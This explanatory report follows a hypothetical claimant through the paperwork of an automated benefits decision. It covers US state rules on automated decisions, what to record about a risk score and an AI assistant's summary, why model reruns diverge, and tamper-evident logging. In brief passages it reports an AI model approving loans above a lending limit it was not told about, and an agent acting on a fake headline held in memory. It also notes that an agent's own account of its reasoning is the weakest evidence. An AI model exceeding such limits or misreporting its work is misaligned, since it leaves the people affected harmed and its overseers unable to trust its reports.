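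### Cost, trade secrets and evasion

The Chamber also objects to the timetable, because businesses may not see the final rules until shortly before they take effect. It wants at least a year to comply, or else a grace period or staged deadlines. The attorney general's office has promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations", but Crenshaw points out that this promise does not bind future enforcement. Crenshaw also points out that the department has published no quantitative estimate of the cost to businesses.

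On trade secrets, Crenshaw argues that people could use disclosed scores to work out how a model operates, which would help competitors and fraudsters. The risk depends on the model. Only people who suffer an adverse outcome can request their data under the Colorado law. At Ms M's agency, everyone the model refers scores either 0.70 or 0.75, so they could learn little from comparing scores except that living alone adds 0.05. A lender that refuses thousands of applicants across a wide range of scores would reveal much more.

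Consumer groups think the rules are too weak. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay filed joint comments in October, and EPIC's counsel testified that many of the draft rules would let deployers keep avoiding responsibility. Kerry Thornhill, a graduate student, made a more specific criticism of the interim draft in Contestability's *Making review rights usable*: applicants have nothing to investigate if they learn only that an employer considered "employment information". They could check the record or dispute the requirement if they learned that the employer recorded four months of relevant experience and required twelve. The criticism also applies to the August draft, which accepts "health condition information" as a specific reason.

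### What counts as meaningful human review

Colorado's statute defines meaningful human review as review by a trained person who has authority to change the decision, considers the relevant primary evidence that is available, and does not default to the system's output. The reviewer must also have enough information to understand the output's purpose and limits, the kinds of data behind it and the principal factors that produced it. Toeslagen's caseworkers would have failed this last requirement. Crenshaw complains that the interim draft demands more than the statute, which he describes as requiring only a trained person with authority to override the decision. His description omits the requirements about evidence, defaulting to the output and principal factors.

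The August draft adds that, where feasible, the reviewer should be neither the person who made the decision nor that person's subordinate. Senior managers may not steer the review, and no automated system may assist with it. The deployer must finish the review within 45 days and, where possible, suspend the adverse outcome in the meantime. It must then give reasons specific to the evidence and keep a record of the reviewer's identity and training, the times of the review, the evidence available and a written justification. Thornhill calls for records of what people considered, but a list of available evidence does not show what the reviewer read.

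One of the draft's examples undermines the definition. In it, a customer who was refused a store card asks for a review, and the reviewer only confirms that the system worked as intended and that the customer's credit score was below the threshold. This is hard to reconcile with the statute's instruction that reviewers consider primary evidence. A reviewer at Ms M's agency could likewise confirm that her points add up to 0.75 and never find the phone call about her new address. In another example, a tenant supplies proof that an earlier investigation had cleared them of alleged lease violations, and the reviewer has to consider it. Ms M should therefore mention the call when she asks for a review.

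### California's narrower test

California's rules on automated decisions also impose their main duties from 1 January 2027. They use human involvement differently, to determine whether the rules apply at all. To be covered, a system must "substantially replace" human decision-making, meaning that the business uses its output to make a significant decision without human involvement. For human involvement to count, the reviewer must know how to interpret and use the output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have authority to change the decision based on that analysis (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*).

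A business that meets all three conditions owes the person nothing under these rules, even if the reviewer nearly always agrees with the system. Meeting the conditions does not establish that the reviewer catches errors in practice. *Comments on Colorado ADMT Rulemaking* (2026), from the technology industry group CCIA, cited California's test when asking Colorado to raise its threshold. The substantial-factor test partly meets that request, because it also considers expertise, authority and independent analysis.

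| | Colorado | California |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Deployers of any size, including nonprofits | Businesses above the revenue or data thresholds in the state's privacy law |
| Public benefits and insurance | Included | Not included |
| Explanation of a decision | Within 30 days of an adverse outcome | On request: how the system processed the person's data, its output and how the business used it |
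| Human review | On request, where commercially reasonable | An opt-out from automation or a human appeal, with exceptions for some hiring and admissions tools |

California's right of access is fairly broad, since it includes the parameters that generated the output. A claimant like Ms M would not qualify for it, because the rules don't cover public agencies or benefits.

### Two notices to Ms M

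Suppose that Ms M's agency is in Colorado, that the law applies to it and that the August draft becomes final. Her caseworker knew the score, read the assistant's summary instead of the full file, found no report of her new address and stopped her benefit. The agency would struggle to show an independent review of other evidence, so it owes her a notice. It might send this one:

> We have reviewed your claim under our program integrity policy. It did not meet our standards, and your payments will stop. We may use automated tools to support our staff.

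This would fail. It cites internal standards, does not reveal whether a system scored her, and omits the score, the date and her rights. It rests on nothing in her file, and an agency that kept no log could send it to everyone. The following notice would probably satisfy the draft:

> On February 8, 2027, we decided to stop your benefit from March 1. An automated system predicted how likely your claim was to contain an error. It gave you 0.75, the highest possible score, and we investigate every claim that scores 0.60 or more. A caseworker who knew your score made the decision after reading a summary of your file written by an AI assistant. The principal reasons are your score and that we have no report from you of your new address. Your score was high mainly because our records show that your January income report was six days late and that you moved. Together these added 0.60 to a starting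 score of 0.10, and living alone added 0.05. You can request the data we used, correct it, and ask for a review by someone who did not make this decision. You can do this through the link below or by calling us. The linked page also gives the system's name, version and developer, and the source of each kind of data.

Ms M can now answer that she phoned about the move, and she knows that the caseworker relied on a summary. The draft may not require the agency to mention the assistant, because the law excludes tools that only summarise, although it does call for information about the role of "similar systems". It probably does not require the agency to include the six days or the individual points either. Judging by the tenant's deposit example, "a risk score of 0.75 based on your income reporting and address history" might be enough for that part of the notice, but it would give her much less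 to check.

To write the fuller version, the agency needs the date it received her income report, the recorded address change, the score and threshold, the model version, the assistant's summary and the caseworker's own reasons. It also needs to know how much each fact added to the score, which it can read directly from the formula because the formula is so small.

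## Recording enough to reconstruct one recommendation

The fuller notice to Ms M contains facts that her agency can supply only if it saved them at the time. A decision record is good enough if a reviewer can tell from it alone what information the system had about her, which version ran, what it produced and what people then did, without phoning the developer, looking her up in today's database or asking the assistant what happened. Toeslagen kept scorecards for several years, but nobody could later reconstruct how its model had selected people.

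### The record of the score

Suppose that the agency scored Ms M's claim on 1 February 2027, a week before it stopped her benefit. The record of the score needs these fields:

| Field | Question it answers | Entry for Ms M |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs, each with its source and date | What did the system know about her? | Income report due 20 January, received 26 January through the online portal; new address, from tax office data of 18 January; lives alone, from her claim form of March 2025 |
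| Model version | Which formula ran? | Version 3.2, with a saved copy |
| Output | What did the system put out? | 0.75, on 1 February at 02:10 |
| Threshold, and who set it | What turned the score into a referral? | 0.60, set by the head of investigations in May 2026 |
| Rank | How did she compare with others? | Joint first of 10,000, with 61 others |
| People not selected | Whom did the system pass over? | 9,800 people, with their inputs and scores; the highest score was 0.35 |
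| Exclusions | Whom did the agency leave out beforehand? | Nobody in February |
| Staff actions | What did people do? | A caseworker opened the referral on 8 February at 09:10, opened the assistant's summary and no other document, and stopped the benefit at 09:31 |
| Staff reasons | Why did they do it? | "Moved without telling us. Income report late." |
| Aftermath | Did the referral hold up? | Notice sent on 8 February; no review yet |

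The dates matter as much as the values. Ms M's claim form is almost two years old and predates her move, so she may no longer live alone. The agency should also copy the values into the log rather than link to her file, because the file can change. By the time someone follows the link, she may have corrected her address.

The entry on people not selected records that nobody scored between 0.35 and 0.70 that month, so any threshold in that range would have produced the same 200 referrals. Ms M would therefore gain nothing by arguing that 0.60 is slightly too low, and would do better to question the extra 0.30 for reporting late and moving together. This entry is easy to overlook because the 9,800 people it covers have nothing to complain about.

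Chernov (2026), in *Brain API*, tested how much such fields add to a log. His prototype uses rules to choose among software services and saves the version of each rule, the circumstances, and the options it rejected. An auditor could answer all six of his audit questions from that record, but only two from an ordinary log of which requests had passed. Chernov wrote the questions himself, and the test cases were software settings, so the result is weak evidence about benefits decisions. Still, an overseer who asks "why her and not someone else?" needs the same kind of information about rules and rejected options.

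### The record of the assistant's work

The log for a language model needs more fields, because the model's output depends on everything in its *prompt*, the text that the software sends to it. The caseworker types one line, and the software adds the agency's standing instructions, documents from the case file and any earlier messages.

| Field | Question it answers | Entry for Ms M |
|---|---|---|
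| Full prompt | What text did the model receive? | The agency's instructions, version 14; the request "Summarise this claim"; 12 documents |
| Retrieved documents | Which parts of her file did it receive? | 12 of 31, saved as they stood that morning |
| Tool calls | What did the software look up or do? | One search of her file, limited to 12 results; the note of her phone call on 14 January ranked 15th |
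| Memory | What carried over from earlier sessions? | Nothing |
| Model version and sampling settings | What ran, and with how much randomness? | The vendor's name for the version; temperature 0.7 |
| Every message | What did the caseworker and the assistant write? | One request and one summary; no follow-up questions |

A reviewer can tell from these entries that the search cut off the note of the phone call, so the model never received it. The agency should raise the limit on the search, since a better language model would have omitted the call too. If the note had been among the 12 documents, the fault would lie in the summarising, and the agency would need a different remedy. A reviewer who had only the summary could not tell the two cases apart.

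Even this record cannot show that the caseworker read the summary carefully. Their written reasons are the best evidence of that, provided they wrote them before anyone challenged the decision.

### What a survey of trading agents found

Much recent thinking about such records comes from finance. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on *agents*, language models that take actions as well as write. The agents in this research trade securities. The paper lists ten signals that a reviewer would want. The table ranks them from most to least often recorded in studies and gives a counterpart for each in Ms M's case.

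| Signal | For a trading agent | For Ms M |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning and confidence | Its stated grounds for a trade, and how sure it claims to be | The assistant's reply if someone asks why it left out the call |
| Time-stamped inputs | The headlines and prices it used, and when they arrived | The late report, the move and the household |
| Model version and configuration | The model, prompt and settings in force | Version 3.2 of the scoring model; the assistant's version and settings |
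| Messages between agents | An analyst agent's message to a trader agent | Anything the scoring model passes to the assistant |
| Evaluation over time | Whether trades made with 90 per cent confidence turn out well | How many referred claims really contained errors |
| State and memory | When a belief entered memory, and which trades used it | Notes that the assistant keeps between sessions |
| Order linked to intent | The purpose, limits and authorisation behind an order | The referral rule, and who approved it |
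| Human intervention | Who approved or overrode the order | What the caseworker did, and why |
| External records | The broker's statement | The phone company's record of her call |
| Identical-input replay | Whether the same inputs produce the same trade | Whether they produce the same score and summary |

Ren and colleagues illustrate the memory signal with an invented trade. On day 1, an agent reads a fake headline about an upgrade and stores the belief that the company's outlook is positive. It buys shares on days 3 and 5. The day 5 order would look plausible on its own, so the log entries need to link the order to the belief and the belief to the headline. The same could happen at a benefits agency if the assistant stored the note "did not report her move" and used it again at Ms M's next review, after the agency had corrected the error in her file.

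In their survey, Ren and colleagues also rank evidence as an auditor would, with the agent's own account of its reasoning at the bottom. The experiments on self-explanations support their reasons for this. Internal records such as logs of tool calls rank above it, followed by reruns and stress tests, then inspection of the model itself, with confirmation by an outside party such as a broker or an exchange at the top. Even a detailed log ranks no higher than the agent's own account if the agent can rewrite it.

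For Ms M, the assistant's claim that her file contained no phone call would be the weakest evidence. The agency's log of the search would be better, and the phone company's record that she rang on 14 January would be better still, because neither the assistant nor the agency could have altered it. But the ranking is based on independence, which doesn't guarantee accuracy. The phone company can confirm that she called but not what she said, and the tax office's data could contain a typing error even though it comes from outside the agency. The ranking also has no obvious place for Ms M's own account, although she may be the only person who knows when she moved.

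Ren and colleagues then checked whether any study recorded enough to reconstruct one trading decision. They looked for five elements: time-stamped inputs, reasoning, the link between the order and its intent, the model version and configuration, and human intervention. No study recorded all five. The four most complete studies recorded three each. One person classified the studies, often from summaries, and Ren and colleagues call the results provisional. The studies describe research prototypes, so banks may keep better records than the literature suggests. Still, the finding suggests that an agency cannot simply copy an established design.

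Most of the list carries over to decisions about people. However, it has no field for those the system did not select, because when an agent buys shares, no one is owed an explanation for not being selected. It also has no fields for the notice that the affected person received, their reply, or the result of a review. An agency has to add all of these itself.

### What replay can establish

*Replay* means running the recorded version of a system again on the recorded inputs to see whether it gives the same output. This is easy for Ms M's score, and version 3.2 should return 0.75. If it returned 0.45, the reviewer would know that the record was wrong somewhere. Since 0.45 is her score without the extra 0.30 for the combination, the most likely error would be that the agency logged the wrong model version.

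Replay is far less dependable for a language model. Khatchadourian's *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) reran agents on identical inputs more than 4,700 times in three finance tasks. According to Ren and colleagues' summary of the results, the largest and most capable models were repeatable in 50 to 96 per cent of cases. Small models were almost perfectly repeatable but gave correct answers only 20 to 42 per cent of the time, so an agency cannot choose a model on repeatability alone.

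Differences between runs of a medical agent can affect a patient's care. *Same Patient, Different Order* (2026) ran agents repeatedly on the same patient's case. In 26 groups of runs with a Llama model, some runs placed an order and others placed none. Of the 72 runs without an order, 61 ended because the agent had marked the task as finished. When agents placed orders, the clinical content rarely differed. The runs usually diverged at the first action. Similarly, one summary from Ms M's assistant might mention her call and the next might omit it, even if both runs received the note.

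### Why the same inputs give different outputs

Some of the variation is deliberate, because the software picks each *token*, or piece of text, partly at random. The *temperature* setting controls how random the choice is. At zero, the software always picks the most probable token, which should make the output repeatable.

Not every vendor lets users set the temperature. *Audit Without Verification* (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 5 rejected the setting and that GPT-5 did not accept it on the connection used. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a test of discrimination by agents, sent identical requests to hosted models whose temperature the researchers could not set. The scores varied about as much as they would at a temperature between 0.5 and 0.9. An open model that the researchers ran themselves at temperature zero almost always gave the same score.

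Even at zero, rounding can change the output. A computer stores each number with a limited number of digits, so the order in which it adds numbers can affect the total. With four digits, 1,000 + 0.4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 0.4 still gives 1,000. But adding the two 0.4s first gives 0.8, and 1,000 + 0.8 rounds to 1,001. *LLM-42* (2026) explains how this affects hosted models. To save time, a server processes requests from several users in one batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the processors add numbers. The summary of Ms M's file can therefore depend on how many other people were using the service at the time.

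A tiny difference matters only when two tokens are almost equally probable, but once the software picks a different token, all the later text builds on it. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), two runs of the same model at temperature zero produced identical reasoning for 93 tokens, differed at the 94th, and ended in opposite outcomes on a programming task. For another model, setting the temperature to zero only delayed the typical first difference from the 5th token to the 56th.

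Hardware and software can greatly affect whether a rerun reproduces the original output. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) varied the type and number of processors and the batch size, always taking the most probable token. According to the summary in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026), models that write out long reasoning diverged on practically every problem within about 100 tokens, and accuracy on a mathematics exam varied by up to 9 per cent. *The Replay Gap* (2026) compared two compressed models under identical settings. Reruns of one diverged in 90 to 96 per cent of cases, while half the reruns of the other never took a different action. An agency therefore has to measure the divergence rate on its own system, because a published figure may be far off.

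Engineers can remove much of this variation by making the order of the sums independent of the batch. One such method slowed the main calculations by about 20 per cent and worked only if the replay used the same type of processor. A newer one, called ReproFuse, gives identical results across processor types. An agency that runs its own model can use these methods, but one that rents a model depends on the vendor to adopt them.

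Vendors sometimes update the hosted models they rent out without telling customers, so the version that the agency tested may not be the one that summarised Ms M's file. By the time she appeals, the vendor may have withdrawn that version. Logging the version name helps a reviewer recognise that the model has changed, but doesn't give the reviewer access to the old one. Databases also change, so if the agency adds Ms M's phone call to the summary page of her file in March, a replay that searches the live file will find it and produce a summary that the caseworker never saw.

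### Using a replay that does not match

*Deterministic Decisions for High-Stakes AI* (2026), which studies recommendations about individual students, argues that any rate of changed recommendations above zero makes later audits unreliable, and favours designs that always give the same output for the same inputs. This is a good reason to use such a design for the score that decides who gets referred. But the argument is too strong as a general claim about logs, because the record of what the assistant wrote on 8 February remains accurate even if the model never produces the same text again.

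*Causal Agent Replay* (2026) takes a more practical approach and treats the model's output as another input to record. For Ms M, the reviewer would rerun the search on the saved documents and check that it returned the same 12. The reviewer would then insert the recorded summary instead of asking the model for a new one, and check that the rest of the software showed it to the caseworker unchanged. These steps all use ordinary software, so their results should match the originals exactly.

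The reviewer can then test the language model separately by sending it the saved prompt perhaps 20 times and reporting how often the new summaries match the original on the point in dispute. Suppose the prompt had included the call note. If 19 of the 20 new summaries mention it, Ms M's summary left it out by chance, and the same will occasionally happen to other claimants. If none do, the assistant probably has a systematic fault, and the agency should look for other people with the same omission. Both conclusions depend on an accurate record of the model version, because a vendor's update could also explain the result.

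### The two draft standards

Two technical standards are meant to fill in the detail that Article 12 of the AI Act leaves out. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) explains that the international standard ISO/IEC 24970 supplies the technical basis, and the European standard prEN 18229-1 builds on it and connects it to the Act. If the EU officially cites the European standard, providers who follow it will be presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers.

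By June 2026, ISO/IEC 24970 had reached its final draft. The European standard, prEN 18229-1, had gone to enquiry, the stage at which national standards bodies comment. Neither had been published by early December. prEN 18229-1 is forecast for publication on 30 May 2027 and the European edition of ISO/IEC 24970 on 14 June 2027, about six months before the logging duty begins.

ISO/IEC's draft international standard *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* (2025) describes a log entry as a timestamp, a source, an event type code, a severity level and the data itself, which can include inputs and outputs. Three kinds of event trigger logging: ordinary operation, such as a user's request and its result; automated monitoring, such as a sign of bias or falling model accuracy; and human oversight. The organisation selects which events to log according to risk and must justify its criteria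 in the technical documentation.

The mandatory content is mostly about errors, judging by the clause-by-clause summary in *EU AI Act* (2025) from VDE, the German electrical engineering association. The summary lists error codes, severity, failed operations, retries and recovery steps, along with times, components and, where privacy permits, user identities. These records would help an engineer find out why a system crashed, but Ms M's score and summary involved no crash or error code.

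The European draft has a similar gap. CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* defines traceability under Article 12 as the ability to reconstruct "a sufficient account of how the system was functioning". This is meant to let an authority or the provider verify that the system matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. An agency could show both without being able to explain a particular referral. However, the draft counts interference with fundamental rights as harm and requires the provider to choose a level of traceability that suits the hazards. A provider that took wrongful benefit cuts seriously as a hazard could therefore justify logging every case. A deployer that wants this should put it in the contract.

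### Every message or selected events

Both drafts favour logging only selected events. This makes sense for a camera or a temperature sensor, which produces a constant stream of nearly identical data. Logging also adds complexity and can slow the system down, as the ISO/IEC draft points out.

The agency's logs take up little storage. This estimate assumes that each score and its inputs take 2 kilobytes, and that a caseworker exchanges ten messages with the assistant about each referred person. It also assumes that each exchange takes 100 kilobytes because the software sends about 16,000 words of documents and instructions with it.

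| What the agency logs | Calculation | Per month |
|---|---|---|
| All scores | 10,000 × 2 kilobytes | 20 megabytes |
| All assistant messages about referred people | 200 × 10 × 100 kilobytes | 200 megabytes |
| All assistant messages, if staff used it for every claimant | 10,000 × 10 × 100 kilobytes | 10 gigabytes |

The first two rows come to about 2.6 gigabytes a year, which fits on a phone. Even at the largest figure, the records would take up only 120 gigabytes a year. Scanned documents and sound recordings would add more. A company whose assistant handled a million such conversations a day would produce a terabyte daily and would have a much better case for being selective about what it records.

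Selection has a further weakness for decisions about people, because someone must decide in advance what will matter. The ISO/IEC draft acknowledges that developers cannot fully know this until the system is running. The missing phone call would have triggered nothing, because the search worked as designed, the summary was fluent and the caseworker raised no objection. Dropping the records of the 9,800 people whom the model did not refer would save less than 20 megabytes a month, and nobody could then check whom it had passed over.

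Privacy is a stronger objection than storage, since a full log amounts to a second copy of many case files. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes a hazard-analysis tool that reduces this problem. For every model call, it records the time, the length and a *fingerprint* of the prompt and the response, which is a short code that changes if anyone alters the text. By default it does not keep the text. An investigator can use the fingerprint to prove that a document is the one the software sent, but not to recover a lost document.

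The agency can log a fingerprint instead of a full copy for any document it already stores elsewhere, if it keeps every version of that document. It needs to log the full text of the assistant's instructions, messages and summaries, because no other copy exists. For claimants it did not refer, the inputs and the score are enough, unless staff also used the assistant on those claimants' files.

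## Keeping the log complete, unaltered and private

To challenge her agency, Ms M would need a log that the agency controls. If she appeals, someone there could alter the entry showing that her caseworker opened only the assistant's summary. A crash could also erase part of the log, or a thief could copy it. The remedies conflict, because a log that nobody can alter is also one whose entries are hard to delete.

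### How a hash chain exposes a change

A *hash chain* gives each entry a fingerprint that depends on the entry itself and on the fingerprint before it:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the entry, hᵢ is its fingerprint and ‖ means "followed by". H is the hash function, which computes the fingerprints. The chain starts from a fixed value, h₀.

Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, which are too laborious to compute by hand. A toy rule works on the same principle: multiply the previous fingerprint by 7, add a number taken from the entry, and keep the last two digits. Starting from 0, three entries about Ms M give these fingerprints:

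| Entry | Original fingerprint | If someone changes entry 2 to "31 documents" |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Score of 0.75 | 0 × 7 + 75 = **75** | **75** |
| 2. Caseworker opened 1 document | 75 × 7 + 1 = 526, so **26** | 75 × 7 + 31 = 556, so **56** |
| 3. Benefit stopped at 09:31 | 26 × 7 + 931 = 1,113, so **13** | 56 × 7 + 931 = 1,323, so **23** |

Suppose someone edits the second entry so that the caseworker appears to have read the whole file. A reviewer who recalculates the chain gets 56 where the log has 26. If the editor replaces the 26 as well, the third entry no longer fits, because its fingerprint should now be 23. (The toy rule would miss a change from 1 to 101, which leaves the last two digits the same. Nobody knows a practical way to find such a substitute for SHA-256.)

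But an editor who can write to the whole log can also replace the 13 with 23. The chain is then consistent again, and a reviewer who has only the log cannot detect the edit.

The agency can close this gap with *checkpoints*. At regular intervals, it signs the newest fingerprint and sends it to an outside party, such as the national audit office. If the audit office received 13 on the evening of 8 February and the chain later gives 23 for the same entry, the chain must have changed. The signature prevents the agency from denying that it sent that fingerprint. An edit to a new entry before the next checkpoint would go unnoticed, so hourly checkpoints protect Ms M better than monthly ones.

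### Who checks the checkpoints

Schneier and Kelsey's 1998 paper, *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, describes a log for computers that an intruder might take over. The computer changes its secret key after every entry and destroys the old one, so an intruder who arrives on Tuesday cannot forge Monday's entries. The paper also describes limits that still apply. Nothing protects the entries written after the takeover, and cryptography can reveal a deletion but not prevent one. Preventing deletion requires a medium that nobody can overwrite, such as a write-once disc or a paper printout.

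Ms M's problem is different, since the party she distrusts has owned the log from the start. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) addresses this case. In its design, outside auditors collect the signed checkpoints and require the owner to prove that each new one extends the earlier ones. The auditors have to do this regularly, because an owner who knows that nobody will examine a checkpoint can tamper with the entries it covers.

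Crosby and Wallach also made the proofs much smaller. With a plain chain, proving that one entry belongs to a log of 80 million could take 800 megabytes of data. They arranged the fingerprints in a Merkle tree instead. The software combines the fingerprints in pairs, then does the same with the results until one fingerprint covers the whole log. A proof needs only the fingerprints that link one entry to that final one, which took about 3 kilobytes for the same log. In a log of 10,000 entries, a proof needs at most 14 fingerprints. The agency could use them to prove to Ms M that her entry is in the log without showing her anyone else's.

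Certificate Transparency uses nearly the same tree in public logs of the certificates that websites use to prove their identity to browsers. Website owners can watch these logs for certificates wrongly issued in their name. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling warn in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* that a dishonest log operator can show different versions of the log to different people. An agency could do the same to the audit office and Ms M's lawyer, so the two should compare the checkpoints they hold.

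Some designs publish checkpoints on a public blockchain. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) reports doing this for $2.30 per 100,000 log entries, but finds it worthwhile mainly when the parties to a dispute have not agreed on a neutral third party. A benefits agency usually has an auditor or regulator that can hold its checkpoints, so it has little need for a blockchain.

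### Entries that never reach the log

If the third entry about Ms M disappeared, the other two would still pass verification, and the log would look as if nobody had stopped her benefit. A checkpoint reveals the loss only if the agency sent that checkpoint after writing the entry. If the entry was never written to the log, no check of the log can reveal that it is missing. An entry can go unwritten when software announces a decision before recording it and the computer crashes in between. It can also go unwritten when staff bypass the system, for instance by pasting a claimant's file into a public chatbot.

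Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, tested a way to prevent the loss of log entries in a crash. The system decides whether an AI agent may take an action, such as issuing a refund. It adds each decision to a hash chain in a database before returning it. If it cannot write the entry, it returns no decision.

Shaw tested this system in 70 runs, with five for each of 13 kinds of fault and five without any. The faults included a crashed database, a cut network connection and a full disk. Each run lasted 75 seconds at 30 requests a second, and each fault lasted 20 seconds in the middle of its run. Shaw sent 155,946 requests in total. A separate program recorded the answers it received and compared them with the log afterwards. It had received 125,112 decisions, and every one was in the log exactly once.

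A test that finds no losses may be unable to detect them. Shaw therefore ran five more tests with a weakened setting, which lets the database confirm an entry before it is safely on disk, and crashed the database each time. Seven decisions were lost, at least one in each test. All five chains still verified, so an agency that relied on verifying the chain would have missed the losses.

The result is encouraging, but the tests were narrow. Everything ran on one laptop, Shaw wrote both the system and the program that checked it, and the tests did not cover a power cut or a dishonest administrator. Each kind of fault was tested in only five runs, so finding no losses among 125,112 decisions does not mean the true loss rate is below one in 125,112.

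Writing the entry first accounted for about 45 per cent of the time the system spent on each decision. One customer could get about 58 decisions a second with 99 per cent of answers arriving within half a second, though the rate ranged from 19 to 64 between repetitions. Each customer has its own chain, and when Shaw pushed the system to its limit, four customers together got about three times as many decisions as one. A rate of 58 a second could seriously restrict a payment network, but Ms M's agency could process its 10,000 monthly scores at that rate in less than three minutes.

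### Decisions that nobody carried out

A complete log of decisions can still mislead a reader about what happened. In Shaw's runs, 287 requests received no answer, although the log contained a decision for each. Another 4,548 decisions missed the two-second deadline after which the product's own client software stops waiting. Under the stricter setting, that software would have cancelled those actions, but the log still recorded them as allowed.

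The log might contain a decision to stop Ms M's benefit even though the payment system never received the instruction. An auditor counting wrongful cuts would then include one that never happened. To avoid this, the agency should give each decision a number and have the payment system record the same number when it acts.

*Janus* (Arslan, 2026) describes a system that holds back an action until the record of its approval is safely stored. Arslan tested it with a real language model and 50 invented loan applications. When the model's instructions left out the lending limit, the model approved six loans above it. An ordinary agent paid out all six, but Janus paid out none because a fixed rule refused them. Janus also recorded what the rule had checked, so that an auditor could repeat the check later. When the instructions included the limit, neither system paid out a loan above it.

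The rule can only check the amount the model enters. If a model reads a request for 40,000 as 4,000, Janus records and approves 4,000, and the log is complete and unaltered but wrong. A flaw in an early version also let a person's approval of a payment of 100 count for one of 1,000,000. Ms M's agency could make the same mistake if a caseworker approved a small reduction in her benefit and the software then stopped it entirely. The log should therefore attach each approval to a fingerprint of the exact proposal the person saw.

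### What to do when the log is down

When the software cannot write to the log, it can refuse to act, or it can act and leave a *gap marker*, a note that something happened without a normal record. In Shaw's system, the client software saves this marker on its own disk before the action goes ahead and sends it to the main log later. According to Shaw, the Tracekit system lets its users choose between these options for each type of action, while NovaFabric never lets recording delay the agent.

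If the system stops acting whenever logging fails, no action goes unrecorded, but every logging fault interrupts the service. Letting it continue keeps the service running, but gives anyone who wants to avoid a record a reason to disable the log. The agency should therefore raise an alarm at the first gap marker and have someone outside the team review every marker.

When the log is down, whether a benefits agency should act depends on what the action does to the claimant. Postponing a referral or a cut for a day does little harm, whereas Ms M could lose her rent money through a decision that nobody can reconstruct. The agency should therefore make no cuts until the log is back. Regular payments should continue, with a marker for the gap in the log, because a claimant without savings may not be able to wait. Refusing every action would hurt new applicants most by holding back their first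 payment, as Toeslagen did to some Dutch parents.

A loan application can usually wait a few hours too, and a lender that refuses someone without a record may be unable to give accurate reasons afterwards. But even a minute's delay to a card payment at the till amounts to a refusal. A lender might let small payments through with a gap marker and hold back large ones, where an unrecorded mistake would cost more.

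The case for acting without a working log is strongest in emergency care. If a system that ranks patients by urgency detects a likely heart attack, staff need the warning whether or not the log works. But unrecorded actions are also dangerous in emergency care, because the next shift may repeat a dose that nobody wrote down. The marker showing a gap in the log has to be visible at the bedside at once, on paper if necessary. The hospital should also assess how well its staff can rank patients without the system. If they can do it almost as well, switching the system off until the log recovers does little harm.

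Agencies need to make these choices in the settings before anything fails. Shaw's system lets actions proceed by default, so an agency that wants to block them has to change the setting.

### The people in the log

The better a log is as evidence, the more it can harm the people in it. Ms M's entries contain her new address, her household and her income. If she moved to escape a violent partner, the address is the most dangerous detail. Claim documents can also reveal illnesses or debts, and name relatives who never dealt with the agency. A thief who broke into the log could take the details of all 10,000 claimants at once.

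The log also records what caseworkers do. Anyone with access can see that Ms M's caseworker spent 21 minutes on her case and opened one document. An appeal reviewer needs to know this, but a manager could use the same data to rank staff by speed. If caseworkers knew that the agency counted the documents they opened, they would soon start opening them without reading them, and the entries would no longer be evidence of a careful review. The agency should therefore use the data only for audits, appeals and misconduct investigations, and tell its staff so.

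Another danger is that a log of real conversations and decisions, which is valuable for training models and testing products, will be reused for those purposes without the consent of the people in it. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* reports on a proposed class action from September 2026, in which two ChatGPT users allege that outside companies review millions of conversations without the users' consent. Whether or not they win, an agency should find out who at the vendor and its contractors can read its assistant's messages.

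### Keeping or deleting: the OpenAI order

Deleting records early protects people from these dangers, but it can also destroy evidence. This conflict came before a New York court when The New York Times and other news publishers sued OpenAI for copyright infringement. They wanted ChatGPT's conversation logs as evidence of whether it had reproduced their articles, and OpenAI was deleting some of those logs.

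Ona Wang, the magistrate judge in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, refused in January 2025 to make OpenAI preserve everything. She asked instead whether the company could separate or anonymise the conversations that users had asked it to delete. By May, OpenAI had still not told her whether it would. Wang (2025) then ordered it to keep all output logs that it would otherwise delete, and to store them separately. The order applied even where a user had requested deletion or a privacy law might require deletion.

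In *The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation et al* (2025), OpenAI objected that the order threatened the privacy of hundreds of millions of users and that no evidence justified its breadth. The court thought it too early to judge whether the burden was proportionate, according to *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies* (Maatman, Donoho and Ryan).

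The two sides eventually negotiated an end to the ongoing preservation duty. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) released OpenAI from preserving new logs from 26 September 2025, but required it to keep most of the logs it had already preserved. Maatman and colleagues explain that the agreement excluded data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, and continued preservation for certain listed accounts. According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), only a small, audited legal and security team can access the retained data, which dates from April to September 2025. The company resumed deleting other conversations within 30 days of a user's request.

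Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reports that in July 2026 the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI for allegedly deleting conversation logs and concealing that it had tools to search them.

By OpenAI's account, the order also covered businesses that had nothing to do with the copyright lawsuit but used its models through the standard programming interface. It did not cover those with a "zero data retention" agreement, under which OpenAI stores neither prompts nor answers. If Ms M's agency had used the standard interface, the order could have kept her case file on OpenAI's servers for months. The agency should negotiate zero retention if it can. Its own log would then be the only copy of what the assistant wrote, so losing an entry would matter even more.

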